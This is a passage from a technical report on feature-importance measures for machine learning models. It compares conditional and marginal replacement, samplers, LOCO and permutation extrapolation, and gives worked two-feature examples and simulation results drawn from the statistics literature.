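Analysts have to estimate the conditional distribution from data, and the score depends on how well they do it. For a linear term, we can write down the effect of every kind of error. Let $v$ be the true variance of the feature given the others, $s^2$ the variance of the analyst's draws given the others, $b^2$ the mean squared error in the centre of those draws, and $c$ the covariance between the draw and the original value given the others, each averaged over the data. Then the test returns

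$$w^2\left(v + s^2 + b^2 - 2c\right)$$

A perfect sampler has $s^2 = v$ and $b^2 = c = 0$, so its score is $2w^2 v$. Draws that are too widely spread or wrongly centred raise the score, and they include impossible values. A positive $c$ means the original value leaks into its own replacement, which lowers the score. Replacing the feature with its conditional mean makes $s^2 = 0$ and halves the score.

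The oldest estimator, which Strobl and colleagues introduced in 2008 for random forests, shuffles the feature within groups of similar rows. According to *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (Zhu and Apley, 2025), the method first picks the features that correlate strongly with the one under test. It then divides the data into bins at the values where each tree splits those features, and shuffles the tested feature only inside each bin. If a bin is so narrow that it holds only one applicant, she gets her own value back and the score is 0. If the bins are wide, they mix applicants who differ a lot, and the shuffle becomes partly marginal. With many features the bins have to be wide, because cutting even ten features into three ranges each makes 59,049 bins.

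A second approach assumes that all the features together follow a multivariate normal distribution, which gives a formula for the conditional distribution. For two standard normal features with correlation $\rho$, the conditional distribution of $x_1$ given $x_2$ is normal with mean $\rho x_2$ and variance $1 - \rho^2$. Burk and colleagues describe this sampler as fast but limited to continuous features. For a feature that is only ever 0 or 1, it can return a value such as 0.37. They compared their R package, xplainfi, with a Python package called fippy, using the normal sampler in both. On simulated data the conditional scores were almost identical. On bike-rental data, where they had coded categories as integers, the packages gave different scores for the year and for whether it was a working day. Burk and colleagues attribute this to small differences between the two samplers and to the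 use of a normal distribution for categorical features.

A Gaussian copula doesn't require each feature to be normally distributed. The analyst uses ranks to convert each feature to a normal scale, estimates the correlations on that scale, draws a value and converts it back. The draws then have the right overall range and shape, even for a skewed feature like income. However, the method still assumes that these correlations describe all the dependence between features.

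A related method predicts the feature from the others and then adds the prediction error, or residual, from another randomly chosen row. In *Disentangled Feature Importance*, Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026) state that this requires the residuals to be independent of the other features. This condition holds for multivariate normal data but is restrictive in general. For instance, spending probably varies more at higher incomes, so adding a rich applicant's residual could make a poor applicant's reconstructed spending negative.

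Wang and colleagues construct a case where averaging hides this error. Let $x_2$ be standard normal, let $x_1$ be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $|x_2|$, and let the model return $x_1$. The correct score for an input is $x_1^2 + x_2^2$, but methods that pool the residuals of all rows give $x_1^2 + 1$. For an input with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 3$, they give 1 instead of 9. Because $x_2^2$ averages 1, both formulas average 2 over the population, so the global score is correct even though the individual scores are wrong. Normal and copula samplers also fail in this way here, since the two features are uncorrelated and the samplers would treat them as independent.

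Knockoffs are synthetic copies of the features, built so that swapping any feature with its copy leaves the joint distribution of all the features and copies unchanged. A copy therefore has the same distribution as the original, given the other features. But it can still depend on the original value, and a copy that resembles the original too closely has a positive $c$ and lowers the score. Burk and colleagues note that knockoffs provide a valid significance test, but that software for data with both numerical and categorical features is less common.

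The remaining estimators learn the distribution with flexible models. Conditional inference trees split the data into regions and draw from the rows in the matching region, which works for both numbers and categories. Adversarial random forests are generative models that train a forest to tell real rows from synthetic ones and improve the synthetic rows until the forest can't tell the difference. They then draw from the resulting joint distribution of all the features. In a dataset of penguins, one such draw replaced a body mass of 3,750 grams with 4,298 grams, given the bird's island, bill length and other features. These models need more time and memory than the normal sampler.

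Wang and colleagues estimate the conditional distribution directly with DR-BART, a Bayesian method that adds up many small trees. They compare it with other samplers in five artificial settings where they could calculate the correct score for every input. Lower numbers in the table are better.

| Setting | DR-BART | Adversarial forest | Subgroups | Pooled residuals | Marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
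| Independent features | 0.022 | 0.144 | 0.008 | 0.590 | 0.008 |
| Correlated features | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.011 | 4.431 |
| Changing spread | 0.449 | 0.454 | 1.173 | 2.685 | 2.065 |
| Interactions | 0.401 | 1.298 | 83.329 | 1.809 | 83.135 |
| Extreme tails | 0.066 | 0.185 | 0.036 | 0.849 | 0.269 |

*Mean squared error of the estimated score for one feature, from Wang and colleagues. "Pooled residuals" is the estimator of Fisher and colleagues.*

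With simple correlation, every conditional sampler did well. With interactions, shuffling within subgroups was no better than ignoring the other features. When the spread varied, the pooled residuals did worse than marginal replacement. When the features were independent, marginal replacement was already correct, so estimating a conditional distribution could only add error. DR-BART had the best average rank, and the pattern held over 50 repetitions. But Wang and colleagues chose the settings and designed some to expose a particular weakness in rival methods.

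They also added up to 20 irrelevant noise features, which change neither the true conditional distribution nor the correct score. The adversarial forest's error rose sharply, presumably because it has to model every feature jointly, while DR-BART's error stayed far more stable. In all these experiments, they fitted the sampler on four fifths of the data and computed scores on the remaining fifth. This split helps prevent leakage, because a flexible sampler fitted on an applicant's row could reproduce her own value.

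### What a nonzero score implies

A conditional score can also support a conclusion about the data. Ewald and colleagues state that if the loss-based score $R_j$ is not zero under conditional replacement, the feature and the outcome are dependent given all the other features. This holds for any model, even one that predicts poorly.

To see why, suppose that spending carries no information about repayment beyond what the other features already supply. Replacing the real value of spending with a drawn one then leaves the joint distribution of the features and repayment unchanged, so the model's expected loss is the same and $R_j = 0$. A nonzero score therefore means that spending does carry additional information about repayment. This argument requires draws from the exact conditional distribution, because with a wrong sampler even a feature that adds no information can get a nonzero score.

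A score of zero supports a weaker conclusion. Suppose one feature determines the average outcome and another determines only how widely outcomes scatter around it. Minimizing squared error requires predicting only the average, so an optimal model can ignore the second feature. That feature then scores 0 even though the outcome depends on it. Ewald and colleagues show that a score of zero implies conditional independence if the loss is cross-entropy and the model is optimal for it. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model predicts the whole distribution of the outcome correctly, so an optimal model cannot ignore the scatter.

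An estimated score is almost never exactly zero, so the analyst needs a significance test. Watson and Wright's conditional predictive impact, from 2021, compares the loss on each test case before and after the replacement and tests whether the average difference is above zero. Burk and colleagues demonstrate it on 5,000 simulated cases where the outcome is $2x_1 + x_3$ plus noise. The feature $x_2$ has a correlation of 0.8 with $x_1$ but no effect of its own, and $x_4$ is pure noise. With knockoffs and a random forest, $x_1$ scored 3.06 and $x_3$ scored 1.87. The score of $x_2$ was 0.004, with a p-value of 0.11 after correction for testing several features, so the test did not find that $x_2$ added anything.

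For a model that had learned the true formula, the exact scores would be $2 \times 4 \times (1 - 0.64) = 2.88$ for $x_1$ and 2 for $x_3$, so the forest's results are about right. The sampler assumed normal features, which was correct in this simulation. Real data would be a harder test because its features may not be normal.

### Comparison with refitting

Statisticians use the name leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) for the rise in loss after retraining a model without a feature. Fisher and colleagues object to comparing two models, as LOCO does, but under certain conditions LOCO estimates the same quantity as conditional replacement.

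Let the loss be squared error and let both models be the best possible. The full model is then $\mu(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x]$, and the best model without feature $j$ predicts the average of $\mu(X)$ given the other features. Removing the feature raises the loss by

$$\text{LOCO}_j = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}\left(\mu(X) \mid X_{-j}\right)\right]$$

Conditional replacement on the full model gives $R_j = 2\,\text{LOCO}_j$. The refitted model predicts the average of the plausible outputs, while replacement makes the full model predict one of them at random, which doubles the increase in error. Du and colleagues include a factor of one half in their definition of the conditional score to make it equal LOCO. Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, identify the quantity both scores estimate as the total Sobol index, an older measure of how much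 of a function's variance involves a given input.

The equality fails when the model is not optimal. Suppose a bank's model makes the best possible prediction and then adds 0.5 times the last digit of the applicant's phone number, rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. The digit is unrelated to everything else. Replacing it with another random digit changes the output, so $D_j = 2 \times 0.25 = 0.5$. The expected loss stays the same because both digits are equally uninformative, so $R_j = 0$. A new model trained without the digit would have a lower expected loss, so LOCO is $-0.25$. The bank's model relies on the digit, but of the three numbers only $D_j$ reflects this. LOCO reflects the benefit of dropping the digit, which is a fact about the data and the training procedure.

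LOCO and conditional replacement can disagree on single inputs even when both models are optimal. In the decomposition above, the displacement term equals the LOCO score for an input, and conditional replacement adds the dispersion. The added term can change which feature ranks first for a given applicant, although the population averages differ only by a factor of 2. Refitting also introduces error. Wang and colleagues tested a setting where the model used $x_1$ only when $x_3$ was positive. LOCO still gave $x_1$ a nonzero score on inputs where $x_3$ was negative, because the refitted model was imperfect. Replacing $x_1$ on those inputs left the output unchanged, so the conditional score was exactly 0.

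Paillard and colleagues analyse how large such errors are when the aim is to learn about the data. They split the error in an estimated loss into two parts. The first comes from the finite test set and shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ cases. The second is the model's excess risk, the amount by which its expected loss exceeds that of the best possible model. Earlier theory assumed that the excess risk shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$. They argue that random forests and neural networks usually learn too slowly for that when there are many features, so the excess risk dominates the error in LOCO. Averaging the scores of several models therefore helps little, because every score includes its model's excess risk. They recommend averaging the models' predictions first and scoring the combined model, which has a lower excess risk. This improves an estimate about the data, but it does not help a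 bank that wants to know about the one model it uses, because the combined model is a different model.

### Does the score underestimate important features?

Zhu and Apley object that conditional scores can be severely misleading when features are strongly correlated. Their example is a linear model

$$f(x) = \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \beta_3 x_3$$

in which all three features are standard normal, $x_1$ and $x_2$ have correlation $\rho$, and $x_3$ is independent of both. Leaving out the factor of 2, the conditional scores are $\beta_1^2(1 - \rho^2)$, $\beta_2^2(1 - \rho^2)$ and $\beta_3^2$. As $\rho$ approaches 1, the first two fall to zero whatever their coefficients. Take coefficients of 1, 1 and 0.3. At $\rho = 0.9$ the scores are 0.19, 0.19 and 0.09, and the order is still right. At $\rho = 0.99$ the first two have dropped to 0.02, and the feature with the smallest coefficient by far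 ranks first.

Zhu and Apley think a score for $x_1$ should be $\beta_1^2$ at every correlation, because adding one unit to $x_1$ always moves the output by $\beta_1$. They also point out that the correlation may not last. If somebody later controls $x_1$ and $x_2$ separately, both will matter a great deal, and an analyst who trusted the conditional scores will have dismissed them. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou compared the two rules in 2021 and preferred the conditional one. Zhu and Apley accept that marginal replacement has a serious fault, because it needs model outputs at inputs far from the training data, but they regard underestimation as equally worrying.

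One alternative builds on accumulated local effects. It moves a feature by a small step in rows whose values are already close to that step, records the change in output, and adds up the changes across the feature's range. The score is the variance of the resulting curve, which is $\beta_1^2$ in the linear example. Because each step stays close to the data, this solves the problem for strong correlation, but not for perfect correlation. If $x_1$ always equals $x_2$, even a tiny step in $x_1$ alone gives a combination that never occurs, and the data don't constrain the coefficient that the method recovers.

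Defenders of conditional replacement agree that $x_1$ scores near zero when $x_2$ almost determines it, but they consider that score correct because $x_1$ adds almost nothing to what the model already has from $x_2$. Fisher and colleagues define their ratio to measure this added contribution. Du and colleagues consider the score well suited to choosing which features to collect or keep, where shared information is redundant, but unsuited to describing which inputs carry the signal that a model uses. In a group of genes that rise and fall together, for example, every gene could score near zero even though the group drives the prediction.

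I find no mathematical disagreement between the two sides.

The dispute is over which question to ask. Someone who plans to change income while leaving spending alone needs the coefficient, and the conditional score would mislead her. If she is instead deciding whether to keep collecting income data, a large coefficient doesn't help her if spending provides the lost information.

Near-zero scores become misleading when an analyst adds them up. Two features that duplicate each other can both score close to zero, but discarding both would remove the information they share. Wang and colleagues therefore also replace features in groups, drawing each group from its distribution given the features outside it. For a model that returns $x_1 + x_2$ with $\rho = 0.9$, each feature scores 0.38 on its own, while the pair scores $2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_1 + X_2) = 7.6$, ten times the sum of the single scores.

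The bike-rental model behaved similarly. During the day, especially in the evening rush hour, the joint score of temperature, humidity and season was well above the sum of their separate scores. Most of the gap came from temperature and season, which largely predict each other. When Wang and colleagues paired humidity with either of them, the gap was much smaller, probably because the feature left out still limited which values could be drawn.

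## Both tests on small models, with numbers

The five examples below have only two features each, so we can work out every score by hand. The score is $D_j$, the expected squared change in output. We calculated the scores for this report except where we cite a source. We treat the distribution of the features as known, so the scores contain no estimation error.

### Two correlated features

Suppose the model returns $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$. The features are jointly normal, each with mean 3 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Replacing $X_1$ with a value $v$ changes the output by $v - X_1$. The score is the average of the square of this change.

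- **Zero.** The average square of any quantity is its variance plus the square of its mean, so the score is $\mathbb{E}[X_1^2] = 1 + 3^2 = 10$.
- **Mean.** With $v = 3$, the score is $\mathbb{E}[(3 - X_1)^2]$, the variance of $X_1$, which is 1.
- **Marginal draw.** The drawn value has the same mean and variance as $X_1$ and is independent of it. The difference has mean 0 and variance $1 + 1 = 2$, so the score is 2.
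- **Conditional mean.** For two normal features with equal variances, $\mathbb{E}[X_1 \mid X_2] = 3 + 0.9(X_2 - 3)$. What remains is $U = (X_1 - 3) - 0.9(X_2 - 3)$, with variance $1 + 0.81 - 2(0.9)(0.9) = 0.19$. The score is 0.19.
- **Conditional draw.** A new, independent remainder $\tilde{U}$ takes the place of $U$, so the score is $\mathbb{E}[(\tilde{U} - U)^2] = 0.19 + 0.19 = 0.38$.

*Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) gives a formula for the conditional mean with any number of normally distributed features, and the formula used here is the two-feature case.

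The replacement rules change the output by very different amounts when $x_1 = 5$ and $x_2 = 4.8$, where the original output is 9.8. Replacing $x_1$ with zero lowers the output to 4.8, and replacing it with the mean lowers it to 7.8. The conditional mean is $3 + 0.9 \times 1.8 = 4.62$, so using it lowers the output only to 9.42. The feature's average level contributes 9 of the 10 units in the zero-replacement score, and its variation between inputs contributes 1.

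Now replace both features with their means. The output is then 6 on every input, and the score is the variance of the original output:

$$\mathrm{Var}(X_1 + X_2) = 1 + 1 + 2(0.9) = 3.8$$

Neither pair of single scores adds up to this. The two mean-replacement scores sum to 2, and the two conditional-mean scores sum to 0.38.

To see where the rest comes from, we can build the features out of a shared component $Z$ and two private ones, $E_1$ and $E_2$, all independent and standard normal:

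$$X_1 = 3 + \sqrt{0.9}\,Z + \sqrt{0.1}\,E_1, \qquad X_2 = 3 + \sqrt{0.9}\,Z + \sqrt{0.1}\,E_2$$

The model adds the features, so $Z$ enters the output twice and contributes $(2\sqrt{0.9})^2 = 3.6$ to its variance. The private components contribute 0.1 each. Mean replacement of $x_1$ removes one of the two copies of $Z$. This halves the contribution of $Z$ to the output, but the test squares the change, so it records only a quarter of the 3.6, or 0.9. The same test on $x_2$ records another 0.9. The remaining 1.8 appears only after replacing both features together. Conditional replacement records even less, because $x_2$ gives a good estimate of $Z$ and the reconstructed $x_1$ therefore restores most of the missing copy.

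König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, give a formula for the part of the joint score that the conditional tests leave out. For a model that adds up its features, the formula has two terms. The first, cross-predictability, is the variance in each feature's contribution that the other feature can predict, here $0.81 + 0.81$. The second is twice the covariance of the contributions, here 1.80. They sum to 3.42, which equals the joint score of 3.8 minus the conditional tests' total of 0.38.

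The covariance term can also be negative. If we change the correlation to −0.9, each feature still scores 1 under mean replacement and 0.19 under conditional-mean replacement, but the joint score falls from 3.8 to 0.2 because the features now mostly cancel each other in the output. An analyst therefore cannot tell from the single scores alone whether replacing both features would change the output a lot or barely at all. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, likewise conclude that the joint importance of a pair is "not recoverable" from single scores, and recommend removing or permuting pairs together.

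An example from König and colleagues makes the negative case less strange. Students get 4 exam points for doing their homework and 2 for attending a review session. Half of them do each, but those who do their homework tend to skip the session, so only an eighth of the students do both and an eighth do neither. The average result is 3 points whether or not students attend. Knowing only whether a student attended therefore doesn't help predict the result, although attending raises each student's result by 2. For a model that outputs the points, homework has a conditional-mean score of 3 and attendance 0.75. These add up to 3.75, which is more than the joint score of 3.

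### The same model at a higher correlation

The model is still $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$, and only the correlation $\rho$ between the features varies. Replacing $x_1$ with its mean gives a score of 1 for every $\rho$, since the variance of $X_1$ does not depend on $\rho$. The conditional-mean score is $1 - \rho^2$, which is 1 when the features are independent, 0.75 at $\rho = 0.5$, 0.19 at $\rho = 0.9$ and 0.0199 at $\rho = 0.99$.

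The model itself has not changed. A bank could use the same formula at two branches and get very different conditional scores for income because income and spending are more closely linked at one of them. As $\rho$ rises from 0 to 0.99, each feature's conditional score falls to about a fiftieth of its original value, while the score for replacing both features with their means, $2 + 2\rho$, nearly doubles from 2 to 3.98.

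The score can fall even when the model doesn't use the second feature. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the model returns $x_1$ alone. At $\rho = 0.99$, $x_1$ scores only about 0.04 under conditional draws, because the unused feature predicts it.

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, call this effect "correlation distortion". To correct for it, they recommend dividing the score by the part of the feature's variance that the other features don't explain. In the example this gives $(1 - \rho^2)/(1 - \rho^2) = 1$ for any correlation below 1, which agrees with mean replacement. With real data, though, the analyst would divide one small estimate by another. At $\rho = 0.99$, an error of 0.01 in the numerator would shift the result by half.

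Some published results appear to contradict the constant score of 1. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, find that permutation importance, a marginal replacement, falls as correlation rises. But they let the model change. In their two-feature example, each feature keeps the same covariance $\tau_0$ with the outcome, so the best coefficient for each is $\tau_0/(1 + \rho)$ and the score is

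$$2\left(\frac{\tau_0}{1 + \rho}\right)^2$$

For $\tau_0 = 0.6$, the permutation test's score falls from 0.72 for independent features to about 0.20 at $\rho = 0.9$. Training gives each feature a smaller weight because the other carries much of the same information, and the lower score correctly reflects that smaller weight.

*Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025) relates the two kinds of score to quantities that statisticians already use. In linear regression, permutation scores line up with the coefficients, while scores from refitting resemble t-statistics. A t-statistic is a coefficient divided by its standard error, and the standard error grows when features are correlated, because the data then contain few cases that tell the features apart. With $n$ cases, noise variance $\sigma^2$ and features of variance 1, the squared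 t-statistic is roughly

$$t^2 \approx \frac{n}{\sigma^2}\,\beta_1^2(1 - \rho^2)$$

Apart from the factor $n/\sigma^2$, this is the conditional-mean score. A large coefficient can still have a small t-statistic, a long-standing caution in regression textbooks.

### Two exact copies

Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ always be equal, with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the model be

$$f(x) = a x_1 + (1 - a) x_2 = x_2 + a(x_1 - x_2)$$

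In the second form, $a$ multiplies only a difference that is zero on every real input. All these models therefore return the common value of the two features, whatever $a$ is, and we could not tell them apart with any amount of data from this population.

When we replace $x_1$ with its mean of 0, the term $a x_1$ disappears, the output changes by $-aX_1$, and the score is $a^2$. By choosing $a$ we can get any non-negative number:

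- $a = 0$ gives a score of 0, because the formula ignores $x_1$.
- $a = 1/2$ gives 0.25, and $x_2$ also scores 0.25.
- $a = 1$ gives 1, and $x_2$ scores 0.
- $a = 10$ gives 100. The model is then $10x_1 - 9x_2$, and $x_2$ scores 81.

Conditional replacement scores 0 for both features and every $a$, even when the formula uses only $x_1$. It also scored 0 when every applicant spent exactly what she earned. Replacing both features with their means scores 1 for every $a$.

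Fisher and colleagues point out that equally accurate models can rely on a feature to very different degrees, and report the range of scores across such models. Here the range starts at 0 and has no upper limit. In practice, the training procedure determines $a$. A procedure that penalizes the sum of squared weights would give $a = 1/2$, which minimizes $a^2 + (1 - a)^2$, and one that tends to drop features might give 0 or 1. The correction that Verdinelli and Wasserman recommend fails for exact copies because the conditional score and the unexplained variance are both zero, which makes the division undefined.

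A simulation by Ewald and colleagues gave a similar result with two nearly identical features that had no bearing on the outcome. The fitted linear model contained the term $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$, which is close to zero on the data. If the features have variance 1, the mean squared change in this term is $0.36^2 \approx 0.13$ when either feature is replaced by its mean, and 0.26 when it is replaced by a draw from its marginal distribution. Ewald and colleagues conclude that permutation importance wrongly assigns importance to uninformative features. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) instead attributes the problem to model estimation, since near-perfect correlation prevents accurate coefficient estimates, and notes that the theoretical score of such features is zero.

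Both explanations assume that the score is supposed to describe the data. The score does correctly describe the fitted model, because the formula includes the coefficient of 0.36.

### A backup that a fixed value can miss

The next model returns the larger of its two features, $f(x) = \max(x_1, x_2)$. The features are again exact copies, but now each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. On real inputs, the output equals their shared value.

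Force $x_1$ to a constant $a$ between 0 and 1. When both features were 1, $x_2$ keeps the output at 1 and nothing changes. When both were 0, the output rises from 0 to $a$. Each happens half the time, so the score is

$$g_1(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}a^2$$

Forcing $x_1$ to 0 therefore scores 0, forcing it to its mean of 1/2 scores 1/8, and forcing it to 1 scores 1/2. A marginal draw is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so it scores 1/4, the average of the scores for 0 and 1. By symmetry, $x_2$ gets the same scores. Forcing both features to 0 makes the output 0 on every input, which is wrong half the time, so the score is 1/2.

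An analyst who uses zero replacement would find that neither feature matters, because each is a backup for the other. Together, though, they determine the output completely. The constant that does the least damage is also 0, so optimal ablation misses the backup too. Li and Janson concede this risk.

If the model returned the smaller feature instead, its outputs on real data would be the same, but the results would reverse. Forcing one feature to 0 would score 1/2, and forcing it to 1 would score 0. Only constants between 0 and 1 reveal the dependence in both models, and an analyst who does not know the formula cannot tell in advance whether to avoid 0 or 1.

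On features that are 0 or 1, the larger value is the logical OR of the two. Researchers who look for circuits in neural networks have the same problem with OR gates. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) tests three search methods on a tiny transformer that computes

$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x - y)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is 1 if either attention head outputs 1. On the single test prompt both heads output 1, and the replacement value is zero. One method, ACDC, goes through the connections and removes any whose loss leaves the output intact. It removes the first head it tries, because the second still produces a 1, and then has to keep the second. It reports one input of the gate, and which one depends on the order of the search. Another method also finds only one input, along with several unnecessary parts, and the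 third finds neither.

Reversing the experiment helps. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes between corrupting one component in an otherwise intact run and restoring one component in a corrupted run. In our example, we would start with both features at 0, where the score is 1/2, and restore one. Whichever feature we restore, the output is then correct on every input and the score drops to 0, so the reversed test finds both. It fails for the smaller-value model, the logical AND, because restoring one feature has no effect while the other is still 0. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) attributes the trouble with OR gates to most current methods only corrupting components.

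Zero replacement misses the backup entirely only because the copies are exact. König and colleagues also work through an OR function, with binary features that agree three times in four. Forcing $x_1$ to 0 then changes the output whenever $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, which happens one time in eight, so the score is 1/8. Conditional draws matter only when $x_2 = 0$, which is half the time. The value of $x_1$ is then 1 with probability 1/4, and the score is

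$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \times \tfrac{3}{4} = \tfrac{3}{16}$$

Here conditional replacement detects more reliance than zero replacement does, but both scores are far below the 5/8 that results from setting both features to 0.

### A term that never acts on the data

A large score can be just as hard to interpret. With the same binary copies, a model could return $x_1$ when $x_1 = x_2$ and $x_1 + K$ when they differ, where $K$ is a constant. Since they never differ in the data, the model returns $x_1$ on every real input.

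Force $x_2$ to 0. When both features were 0, they still match and the output stays at 0. When both were 1, they now differ and the output jumps from 1 to $1 + K$. The score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0 + \tfrac{1}{2}K^2 = \tfrac{K^2}{2}$$

With $K = 10$ the score is 50, which is 200 times the output's variance of 1/4 on real data. The entire score comes from a term that never contributes to predictions on real data. Forcing $x_2$ to 1 gives the same score, because the mismatch then occurs on the other half of the inputs. Replacing $x_2$ with a draw from its marginal distribution also gives $K^2/2$. Mean replacement does worse, with a score of $K^2$, because 1/2 differs from both possible values of $x_1$ and so activates the term on every input. A search for the best constant would choose 0 or 1 and still give $K^2/2$.

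Forcing both features to 0 scores 1/2, because two equal values cannot trigger the term. For any $K$ above 1, this is a smaller effect than forcing just one feature to 0. Conditional replacement of either feature alone scores 0 because the features are exact copies.

Forcing $x_1$ to 0 changes the output only when both features were 1. The output then goes from 1 to $K$, so the score for $x_1$ is $(K - 1)^2/2$. At $K = 1$ this score is zero, because the mismatch term adds back exactly what the output loses when $x_1$ is set to 0. The analyst would conclude that the model relies on $x_2$ and ignores $x_1$, even though it returns the value of $x_1$ on every real input.

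The usefulness of the $K^2/2$ score depends on where the term came from and what could happen to the inputs. Suppose the features are readings from two sensors on the same machine, and an engineer added the term to raise an alarm if the sensors ever disagree. They have agreed so far, but the model depends on the second sensor, and anyone planning to disconnect it should know that. A conditional score of 0 would not show this dependence. If the term is instead an accident of training, $K^2/2$ measures how the model behaves on inputs that may never occur. Such accidents can also happen when features are correlated but not identical. Hooker and Mentch trained random forests on an outcome that depended only on $x_1$, and away from the data the forests also responded to a correlated $x_2$.

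The table lists the scores for all five examples. The scores are for $x_1$, except that the single-feature scores in the last column are for $x_2$.

| Replacement | $x_1 + x_2$, $\rho = 0$ | $x_1 + x_2$, $\rho = 0.9$ | $x_1 + x_2$, $\rho = 0.99$ | Copies, $a x_1 + (1-a)x_2$ | Binary copies, $\max(x_1, x_2)$ | Binary copies, $x_1$ plus $K$ if they differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10 | 10 | 10 | $a^2$ | 0 | $K^2/2$ |
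| One | 5 | 5 | 5 | $2a^2$ | 1/2 | $K^2/2$ |
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 1 | $a^2$ | 1/8 | $K^2$ |
| Marginal draw | 2 | 2 | 2 | $2a^2$ | 1/4 | $K^2/2$ |
| Conditional mean | 1 | 0.19 | 0.0199 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional draw | 2 | 0.38 | 0.0398 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both features zero | 38 | 39.8 | 39.98 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both features at their means | 2 | 3.8 | 3.98 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

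## Results on inputs the model has never seen

The five worked examples used known formulas, so even an impossible pair of values had an exact output. Most models are learned from data, which constrain their output only near combinations of values that occur in the data. When an analyst gives an applicant who earns 2,000 a month another applicant's spending of 9,000, the output is an extrapolation that depends on how the learning procedure happened to extend the model beyond the data. The score then partly reflects that extrapolation.

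Shuffling a feature creates many rows unlike those the model has seen. If two standard normal features have a correlation of 0.9, their values differ by less than 0.88 in 95% of real rows. After an analyst shuffles one of them, the difference exceeds 0.88 in 54% of rows. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, give the example of a model that uses both gender and pregnancy status. Shuffling pregnancy status tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

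To see what this does to the score, let $\mu(x)$ be the true average outcome for features $x$, let $e(x) = f(x) - \mu(x)$ be the fitted model's error, and let $\tilde{X}$ be a row after the replacement. A model that fits well has $e(X)$ close to zero on real rows. Its output-based score is then approximately

$$D_j(f) \approx D_j(\mu) + 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[(\mu(\tilde{X}) - \mu(X))\,e(\tilde{X})\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[e(\tilde{X})^2\right]$$

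$D_j(\mu)$ is the score of the true function. The other two terms depend on the model's error at shuffled rows, and good accuracy on ordinary test data does not limit that error. The middle term can be positive or negative, and the last can only raise the score.

Hooker and colleagues distinguish two complaints about permutation tests that critics often confuse. The first is that $D_j(\mu)$ itself treats correlated features as if somebody could change them separately. They accept that this suits some applications and not others. Their main complaint is that the error terms make the score wrong even for an analyst who wants $D_j(\mu)$.

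### The ten-feature simulation

In the first version of that paper, Hooker and Mentch tested this on data with a known linear truth:

$$y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + 0x_6 + 0.5x_7 + 0.8x_8 + 1.2x_9 + 1.5x_{10} + \varepsilon$$

Each feature is uniform between 0 and 1, and the noise $\varepsilon$ has a standard deviation of 0.1. The features are independent except for $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are drawn from a Gaussian copula with correlation 0 or 0.9. Hooker and Mentch trained three models on 2,000 rows: a random forest, a neural network with one hidden layer of 20 units, and a linear regression. They shuffled each feature in turn, ranked the features by the rise in squared error, and averaged the ranks over 50 simulated datasets. Since the first five features have the same coefficient and spread, they should tie.

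With independent features, the linear regression, the forest and the network all ranked the features correctly, including ties. At a correlation of 0.9, the linear regression still did, but the forest and the network ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, and often above $x_9$, which has a larger coefficient.

More data helped only partly. Hooker and Mentch lowered the coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$ to 0.8 and varied both the correlation and the number of rows, from 100 to 5,000. With weak correlation, the distortion disappeared in the larger samples. With strong correlation, the pair's average rank, counted from the least important feature, fell as the data grew but never went below 5. (The text of the paper gives 5 as the theoretical value. The coefficients imply 4, because the pair ties with $x_8$ above $x_6$ and $x_7$, and a figure caption in the paper also has 4.)

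Their theorem explains the linear regression's result. If least squares produced the coefficients $\hat{\beta}_j$, the total rise in squared error over the $n$ training rows, averaged over all shuffles $\pi$, is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\mathrm{VI}_j\right] = 2n\,\hat{\beta}_j^2\,s_j^2$$

with $s_j^2$ for the feature's variance on those rows. The proof splits the rise in loss into the squared change in output and a cross term, as in the earlier formula for $R_j$. Least squares leaves residuals that are uncorrelated with every feature on the training rows, so the cross term averages to zero. The squared change gives the right-hand side, which contains only the feature's own coefficient and spread. Dividing by $n$ gives the familiar marginal score for a linear term, $2w^2\sigma^2$. The later version of the paper averages the outputs over the draws first and so gives $\beta_j^2$ for a feature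 with variance 1, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

The theorem shows that correlation does not enter the score of a fitted linear model, but it does not guarantee that the model is accurate far from the data. In this simulation the model was accurate there because the true relationship was linear, so the fit to the diagonal band of data also held in the empty corners.

### How a forest fills an empty corner

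In a smaller simulation, Hooker and Mentch generated 200 rows with two features at correlation 0.9 and an outcome equal to $x_1$ plus a little noise, trained a forest of decision trees, and repeated this 100 times. Within the data, the forest's predictions depended almost entirely on $x_1$, but away from the data they also depended on $x_2$, even though the outcome does not.

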